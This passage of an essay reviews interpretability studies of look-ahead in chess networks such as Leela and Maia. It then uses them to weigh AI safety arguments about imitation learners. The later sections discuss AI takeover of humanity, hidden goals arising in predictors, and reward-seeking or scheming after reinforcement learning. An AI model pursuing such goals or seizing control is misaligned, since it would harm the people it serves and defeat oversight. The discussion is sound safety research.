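For patching, they altered a single square or piece and kept the alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's landing square also matter, as expected. Patching the most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

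Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the decision. Attention heads are parallel units within a layer, each with its own pattern of connections between squares. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting that one connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

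Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. Jenner and colleagues took the heads that matched the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where it would land. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer solutions, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. If the network were only marking the square as weak, that wouldn't explain why the type of piece matters.

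Their probe gives every square y on the board a score for being the third move's landing square:

score(y) = h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c.

Here h_y stands for the activations on square y and h_t for those on the first move's landing square. Training adjusts the matrices U and V and the constant c. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a random network.

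The random network is a weak control because a probe with useful features of the current board might infer the third move from the first. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a stricter control to an image model that draws its chosen move. Probes on the model's activations predicted the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up better than probes given the board and the correct first move. This result makes it less likely that such probes succeed only by guessing the obvious continuation, but it doesn't show that the image model uses the future moves.

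Jenner and colleagues say that they can't describe Leela's algorithm exactly, and that they studied only one line of play without testing whether Leela compares several. Their puzzles are also unusually complex, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

The best evidence for look-ahead in Leela concerns the player's own next move. The evidence is weaker for the opponent's reply, because patching the reply square had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. Either explanation is plausible, but avoiding a trap like the one in the queen example depends on seeing the opponent's reply.

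### How far ahead, and along how many lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. The probes were less accurate for later moves. For the seventh move they were poor, but still better than probes on a random network. The attention head L12H12 also carried information from the landing square of the fifth move to that of the first.

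The effect depended heavily on the type of sequence. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect when the opponent had captured the player's piece on each of the two previous turns, but almost none when the fifth move itself captured the piece the opponent had just moved. Similar patterns held for the third and seventh moves, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances. Such a mechanism is more general than a memorised sequence but less general than a search that can follow any legal line. Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

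Cruz also concludes that Leela considers several lines at once, based on 609 puzzles in which the network split its probability about equally between two good first moves. Patching the square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more probable. This suggests that later moves in both lines affect the choice.

This doesn't show that the network compares the lines. Move probabilities have to add to 1, so anything that lowers one move's score raises the other's probability, even if the network scores the two moves separately. When both lines had the right pattern, attention head L12H12 carried information along each one, with no sign that any passed between them.

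Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into many small features and, for each of the network's top two moves, identified the 100 features with the most influence on that move. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. The average overlap was 7%, which corresponds to about 13 shared features out of 100. When the network's output strongly favored one move, the overlap was under 2%. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move far more than those for the other move.

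Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The network appears to assess moves separately, then compare them when it turns its scores into probabilities. A general search would also use its results for one move to decide how much further to examine another, and none of these experiments found that.

One position from Lin and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a reliable search of any depth, because trying each legal move and checking whether the game was over would have found a checkmate. White can mate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for a different queen capture. Removing a white pawn that was near White's own king and had nothing to do with the checkmate raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute the original low probability to the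 network giving too much weight to defence.

### Finding the right move and playing another

Other parts of a network can override its look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer to show which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, this showed that an intermediate layer favoured the correct move and the final layer replaced it. Nearly half of these "forgotten" puzzles ended in checkmate.

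The evidence for look-ahead was much the same in forgotten puzzles as in solved ones. The third move's landing square again had a large effect, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Reducing the weight that a late layer gave to the opponent's threats recovered 72% of them. This supports the explanation that a general tendency toward safe play had overridden the correct move.

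In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the network's own value estimate was more favourable after the correct move than after the chosen one. Running the network on both resulting positions and comparing the estimates would therefore nearly always have favoured the correct move. The policy doesn't reliably make even this comparison in a single pass.

Together, the results for Leela are evidence that it looks ahead along particular lines in some tactical positions, sometimes for several candidate moves in parallel. They don't show that it runs a general search that compares lines and selects which to extend.

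### What Leela had to learn

The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned to match the results of tree searches run by an earlier Leela model. Its training targets therefore reflected many future positions, and a network that could work out the continuation would match them better. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* ran the training search on forgotten puzzles and found that it put an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move, so the training targets for those positions would have favored that move.

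A human-move predictor has to predict blunders too. If it detected a trap that weak players fall into, it would predict their moves less accurately unless it also learned that they miss the trap. Look-ahead could still help it predict the moves of players who do see the trap, so training on human games may encourage look-ahead to some extent. But the Leela results can't show how strong this effect is, or whether it's enough for the networks to develop look-ahead.

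Jenner and colleagues suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' search-free network may also look ahead, because it resembles Leela in design and strength. But like Leela, it learned from the results of a search.

### What researchers have found in human-move predictors

Adam Karvonen trained Chess-GPT, a small language model, on the text of human games without ever giving it the board. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026), Karvonen showed in 2024 that the model still represents the current board and uses that representation to choose moves. Karvonen also found that it represents the players' skill.

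In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, and the larger model's win rate against Stockfish fell from 70% to 17%. Strengthening the model's internal representation of skill restored a significant part of its ability. Random moves look like the work of weak players, so some of the bad play may have been a reasonable prediction of what such players would do next, rather than a sign of shallow pattern matching. These experiments concern the current board and the players, not future moves.

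*Playing Dumb*, the most detailed study of Maia-2, also concerns the current board. It uses positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. Probes tested for 172 concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. Their average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by about half a percentage point across ratings. Maia-2 therefore represents these facts about equally well whether it is imitating a weak player or a strong one.

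The researchers then retrained only Maia-2's final layer, with a separate version for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14% to 83%. Training the layer only on activations from the highest rating worked almost as well. The final layer can only reweight what earlier layers provide, so most of the information needed for the better move was already in their output.

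Part of the gain came from choosing the right version for each position, which amounts to specifying which concept matters. Versions trained on other concepts usually did worse than the original Maia-2. Weak players often struggle to notice which threat matters, and the experiment removed much of that difficulty.

By contrast, the probes that Tang and colleagues trained recovered evaluations of the whole position better at high ratings. How good a position is depends on what can follow, so longer look-ahead at high ratings could produce this result, but so would better judgement of the current board. *Playing Dumb* leaves concepts that span several moves to future work.

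Maia-3 is more comparable to Leela because it also keeps separate activations for each square. Monroe and colleagues broke its computation into 8,192 features and found many that correspond to familiar tactics. Some respond to forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and some to pins, in which a piece can't safely move because it shields a more valuable one. Forks and pins matter because of the capture that may follow, but a network can recognise both from the current board without representing that capture. Monroe and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and say that understanding how the network's attention supports planning will take deeper work.

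Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in the medium-sized Maia-3 in turn and measured how much each removal changed the score of a given move. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted the heads that mattered towards later layers, by an average of 0.9 layers for knight forks and about 0.5 for forks by other pieces. Litman compares this to the finding that human experts plan further ahead than novices.

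The rest of the data gives little support for that comparison. The shift also occurred for quiet moves and blunders. If later layers were calculating further ahead, the shift should be larger for longer combinations, but it was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves. For sacrifices, whose benefit usually comes later, the shift was no greater than for the best alternative move in the same position. A higher rating setting apparently brings more specialised heads into use, but later layers don't correspond to later moves in the game.

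Litman's earlier work on the smallest Maia-3 shows how ablation can mislead. One head assesses knight moves in general, but it first looked like a fork detector because removing it greatly lowered the scores of knight forks, while removing any other head in the same layer did almost nothing. That result was correct, but the experiment had tested only knight moves. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026) reports that removing the head barely affected forks by pawns. One of the head's main effects was to lower the scores of pointless knight moves.

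Pattern recognition is enough to explain what researchers have found so far inside the human-move predictors, but each of their experiments could have missed look-ahead if it was there. Maia-3 is the natural model to test for look-ahead, since Jenner and colleagues' square-by-square patching should work on it with few changes. Because Maia-3, unlike Leela, takes a rating as input, researchers could also keep the position fixed, patch the landing square of a follow-up move, and see whether the effect grows as the rating rises from 1100 to 2400.

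## What the chess results imply for arguments about imitating goal-directed agents

Engines that play to win and networks that predict human moves can share a design and differ only in their training targets. Comparing them is a small test of a broader dispute about AI, over whether a model trained to imitate people will pursue their goals further than the people themselves do.

### Copying limits and copying restraint

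Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a highly advanced model trained to imitate humans very likely wouldn't take control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they had it, so a model that did these things would be a very poor imitation. Training works against poor imitation, so in their words, "powerful forces of optimization are seeking a target that is fundamentally existentially safe".

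The chess version of the argument is more modest. A human-move predictor gets no credit in training for finding a better move than the one the person played.

One objection, which Cohen and Hutter attribute to David Krueger, is that achieving a goal optimally is often a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would. A model might therefore learn the simpler idea and apply it in situations unlike its training data. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model able to seize control of humanity would surely also be able to distinguish human planning from optimal planning. The training data contain many examples of the difference.

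Chess is a favorable case for this objection, because "play the best move" is a much shorter description than "play like someone rated 1100". The networks still learn the behavior with the longer description. When Allie sampled from its policy against players rated 1100, it performed close to their level.

Krueger's argument also implies that play might improve outside the range of the training data. Most of the evidence suggests otherwise, since Chess-GPT won far less often after random opening moves. UniMaia did become stronger again at ratings below those in its data, but that strength apparently came from the Leela network inside it rather than from imitation. Other models that were first trained for something else and then trained to imitate could also show their earlier abilities outside the imitation data.

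A commenter named Matthew, replying to Cohen and Hutter on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts their conclusion but not their reasoning. He argues that no human has taken control of humanity because no human could, so the lack of a takeover is weak evidence of what people would do if they had the power. He thinks imitators are probably safe because they will lack that power too, but he considers this a poor guarantee in the long term.

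The chess results fit Matthew's account better than one based on motives. Players rated 1100 want to win about as much as players rated 2500 do. They lose because they overlook things, and a network that plays at their level has copied those oversights. Its moderate strength comes from this copied limit on ability, so anything that lifts the limit will make it stronger.

Another participant in the forum discussion replied that most people lose interest in further wealth and power beyond some point, and that a good imitator would do the same. Chess can barely test this, because no position is so good that a player stops wanting to win. The closest parallel is resignation. A program built only to maximize its results would play on in a lost position in case the opponent blundered, but Allie resigns in most of the positions where people do. It has copied a human convention that slightly reduces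 its chance of winning. Because the reduction is so small, this is little evidence of whether an imitator would copy restraint when a great deal was at stake.

### How able a predictor has to be

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objects to the idea that imitation stops at the human level. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that predicting what someone will do can be much harder than doing it. Anyone can write a password followed by its hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. If a text gives the hash first, predicting the password requires reversing the hash.

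Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. A predictor that knows which errors a person will make could play that person, the way an actress plays a character, without being as prone to error. Prediction is also harder because a person may spend hours on a piece of text, while a language model has to predict each next word in one pass through a fixed number of layers.

How much chess ability a network needs to predict players' moves depends on what those players notice and how they respond to it. Suppose a set of positions look alike, but in half of them taking a pawn loses the queen. Strong players take the pawn 90% of the time when it is safe and 20% of the time when it isn't. A network that can't detect the trap does best by predicting 55% in every case, for an average loss of 0.69. A network that detects the trap can reduce the loss to 0.41.

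Now suppose that weak players take the pawn 90% of the time when it is safe and 80% when it isn't. Detecting the trap then lowers the predictor's loss only from 0.42 to 0.41. In these invented examples, the reduction is more than 25 times as large for the strong players, and there would be no reduction for weak players if they took poisoned pawns as readily as safe ones. Predicting a mistake therefore doesn't always take more ability than making it. Extra ability helps when people see some dangers and miss others, and the predictor has to work out which ones they will miss.

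Search improves predictions more for stronger players, and Stockfish's evaluations improve Matilda's predictions most for the highest-rated players tested. UniMaia, which builds on a network trained to play well, became a good predictor after training on comparatively few human moves. Superhuman skill can evidently help with predicting people, but it is far from sufficient, since Stockfish on its own predicts human moves poorly.

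Maia-2 comes closest to Yudkowsky's actress. It represents threats about equally well at every rating setting, and retraining only its final layer turned most of the blunders it made at low rating settings into best moves. But a single network that imitates everyone from beginners to experts will naturally learn things that beginners don't know. Yudkowsky's argument predicts superhuman ability only if the network also learns things that the best players it imitates don't know, and these results don't show that.

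Freethink's *Meet the chess AI you might actually beat* reports the Maia team's view that good moves are easy to predict and errors are hard. This is weaker support for Yudkowsky than it sounds, because although predicting some errors takes deep knowledge of the player, others are close to random, and no amount of ability would help predict them.

The results don't support the general claim that a predictor must be more capable than the people it predicts. Maia 1900 is the best of the original networks at predicting players rated 1900, but it plays much worse than they do. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that its predictions are far from perfect. A perfect predictor that sampled moves from its policy would play as well as the players it predicts, so the gap in strength reflects how far Maia is from perfect prediction.

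Commenters on the post disagreed about the same gap between perfect and good prediction. Yudkowsky calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. One critic replied that human ability isn't enough to do the task perfectly, but that this doesn't make the task harder than being human, because people don't do their own tasks perfectly either. A defender read the post as a claim about incentives, that training keeps rewarding improvements after a model reaches the human level. The chess results are compatible with the defender's reading. But knowing which changes training would reward isn't enough to predict which ones a network of a given size will make.

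*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues more specifically that a model that predicts humans well should contain machinery for long-term optimization, because humans pursue long-term goals. The model might use this machinery only to predict, but later training might repurpose it to pursue goals of the model's own. Hubinger and colleagues still expect hidden goals to be less likely in predictors than in most other advanced models, partly because "predict the data" is a simple goal to learn. They think that carefully prompted predictors are the safest known route to human-level and slightly superhuman ability.

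*Searching for Search* (2022) proposes looking for internal search in chess models, because a transformer may need to consider future lines to predict games. It also gives reasons to doubt that transformers search this way. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't send information back to an earlier one, so it can't run a long search in a single pass. It would also have to learn the same calculation separately for each stage of the search that needs it.

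Leela looks ahead a few moves along particular lines, which is about what these constraints would allow. But Leela learned from a search, and nobody appears to have tested Maia or Allie for look-ahead in the same way, so the premise of Hubinger and colleagues' argument remains unconfirmed for models that imitate humans.

A negative result would also be hard to interpret. *Searching for Search* notes that human players often look for threats, which any good plan has to deal with, instead of listing moves. A network that did this might never represent a future move in a form that a probe could find. Its search would look much like the threat recognition that researchers have found in Maia-2. A follow-up post, *Searching for Searching for Search*, concludes that the whole project may be too conceptually confused to be worth pursuing.

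Even a network that contains a planner need not act on its plans. Cohen and Hutter make this point against another of Yudkowsky's arguments, that a model able to simulate human planning has the ability to plan somewhere within it. A planning routine takes a goal, a set of available actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. If the rest of the network uses that plan to predict what a person will do, nothing carries it out. Leela partly illustrates this, because in some puzzles its intermediate layers favour the winning move and its final layers replace it with another. A predictor could in principle work out the winning line and still give most of its probability to the blunder a person is likely to make. Planning stays separate from acting only while the prediction objective controls the output, and Hubinger and colleagues are concerned about what happens when another objective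 takes over.

### Building a stronger player from an imitator

*Foom & Doom 2*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), helps distinguish what a network tends to do from what someone can build with it. Byrnes observes that a language model trained only on text turns predictions directly into behaviour, so if it predicts that the next letter is "a", it outputs "a". People, by contrast, can expect something and then decide separately what to do about it. Byrnes therefore thinks Yudkowsky's actress analogy is misleading, because the model contains no separate performer who chooses whether to play the part.

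Byrnes's description fits Maia's policy, because Maia plays the move the policy predicts, but it doesn't fit the value estimate, which has no effect on the move without search. A search uses that estimate to choose between moves, so the combined program selects for winning even though the network is unchanged.

Sampling at low temperature lifted the Transcendence model trained on players rated up to 1000 well above the level of those players, without adding a planner or a goal. The network still tends to predict what weak players do, but low temperature concentrates the sampling on the moves it predicts as most likely.

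Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a limit on how likely an imitator is to cause an event that would have been unlikely if the person it imitates had acted throughout. Their imitator can ask that person what to do, and it asks less often as it learns. The limit applies to an imitator that acts on its predictions as intended. Players rated 1000 would be very unlikely to take a third of the points from the weakest Stockfish level in the Transcendence experiment, but a model trained on their games does so regularly after a change to one sampling setting.

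A user might ask the predictor for a game that White wins and let it choose White's moves. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) explains why this can fail. If an action in the data is often done clumsily and rarely done well, the predictor predicts a bad outcome when that action is taken. The paper calls this predictor-policy incoherence.

A knight sacrifice shows how it works. Suppose 20% of weak players make the sacrifice, but only 5% of those have seen the follow-up. The players who have seen it win 90% of the time and the others win 10%, so the sacrifice wins 14% of the time overall. A quiet move wins 50%. Asking for a win lowers the probability of the sacrifice from 20% to 6.5%, although it is the best move for anyone who knows how to continue. (These figures are also invented.)

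The opposite failure can occur with strong players, who usually sacrifice only after calculating the follow-up. The same paper uses the term "auto-suggestive delusions" for errors that can arise when people act on information the predictor can't see. After sampling a sacrifice, a model may predict later moves as if the player had calculated a follow-up, even though no one has. The result would resemble the sacrifice without a follow-up that one of Allie's opponents complained about, though a simple misprediction could look the same.

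Search can correct both kinds of error, because it tests whether the model itself can find the continuation. But it then depends on the forecasts at the end of each line. Hubinger and colleagues warn about this kind of planning. If a predictor forecasts what a camera will show, someone who always picks the action predicted to show the happiest people could end up with people who only look happy on camera. Allie's value estimate once favoured the side that was a queen down. A search that relied on such a forecast would steer towards the wrong positions, though in chess the mistake shows up within a few moves.

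All of this is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's position. They say that highly capable long-term planning agents are dangerous and need restrictions, and they ask regulators to treat imitation learners differently. A search built around an imitator would count as a planning agent. But the chess results suggest that an imitator is easy to turn into a planner. It can take just a short program that runs 50 rollouts per move, and a rule based only on how the network was trained would miss it. A commenter on *Searching for Searching for Search* notes that search added from outside is much easier to identify than search inside a network, but that its power is hard to judge without understanding the network. In chess, players can at least measure that power by playing games.

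Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, expects developers to make this kind of addition because they will want more ability than imitation alone can provide. He agrees that imitators are not ruthless by default, since the people they imitate aren't, but argues that they can't get far beyond human data without some process that selects actions for their results. In his view, such a process makes an AI ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent that.

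When Jacob and colleagues added search to Maia, their results showed part of the trade-off between playing well and imitating people. A mild search made the program both a better player and a better predictor of strong players' moves. A more aggressive search made it stronger still but less accurate at predicting them. Strong players also try to choose moves that lead to good results, so some search made the program more like them. It became less like them when it searched for advantages they would not have found or cared about.

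### What chess leaves out

Most of the training games are blitz, in which people have little time to plan, so success at predicting them is little evidence of whether a model can imitate a research project or a business plan that takes months. Yudkowsky's point about time is also stronger for text, where one pass through the network may have to replace hours of thought. The best reply is that language models can write out intermediate steps instead of doing everything in one pass. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this helps, but note that a user who relies on the written reasoning still has to trust the kind of reasoner the model is predicting.

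Chess programs can also simulate moves exactly, because the rules determine what each move does, so a search can look several moves ahead without error. A program that plans in the outside world has to predict the consequences of its actions, and its errors can accumulate. Building a strong planner from an imitator should therefore be harder there than in chess, which favours the hopeful side. Byrnes would answer that the difficulty only delays the result, because the economic reward for succeeding is so large.

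All the players in the data also have the same clear goal, so the chess results can show whether an imitator copies people's ability, but hardly anything about whether it copies their kindness, caution or respect for rules. Cohen and Hutter's argument depends partly on those traits, and they could say that the chess results don't test the strongest part of their case. Matthew would answer that nobody knows what would motivate people who had extreme power, so nobody can say what a faithful copy of them would do.

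A chess network picks one of a few dozen legal moves, and none of them affects anything off the board. The dangers that worry Hubinger and colleagues therefore could not appear in chess, even if a network had a tendency towards them. Games are also short, typically around 40 moves per player, while a language model may act through thousands of steps. The drift that Li and Jiang looked for in chess would have much more time to build up in a language model.

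The most important difference is that developers usually train language models further after imitation, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all leading language models as trained this way, with a KL penalty for straying from a purely predictive model, like the penalty in Maia's search. They show that such a penalty is not reliable when the predictive model was trained to predict trusted behaviour. Hutter and Michael Cohen also wrote the hopeful paper, but their optimism does not extend to systems of this kind.

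The chess results support a mild version of the same warning. Even with the penalty that made Maia 1900's predictions most accurate, the version with search easily beat the plain network. Such a penalty measures how far behaviour departs from the original predictions, and a small change in the right positions can greatly affect the outcome.

People disagree about how much the later training matters. Byrnes estimated in 2025 that about 99% of the explanation for a language model's skilful outputs was that people would write something similar. In his made-up example, a model finds a difficult proof 0.1% of the time after imitation and 30% of the time after further training, so imitation is most of the reason the model can find the proof at all. He added that the estimate might stop holding as the use of reinforcement learning grows, and that concern about scheming should then grow with it.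 The example can also support putting more emphasis on the later training, because a user would notice a 300-fold increase in success.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two possibilities for a model trained with human feedback. It may still be a predictor, now restricted to the kinds of text that earn high ratings, or the training may have turned its machinery for predicting goal-directed people into an agent that seeks the reward. They consider the first possibility plausible but uncertain. The human-move predictors can't help decide between the two, because their training stops at imitation. The nearest chess case is the Leela network that learned from a search and then trained further on games against itself, but the search it learned from was a machine that already played to win.
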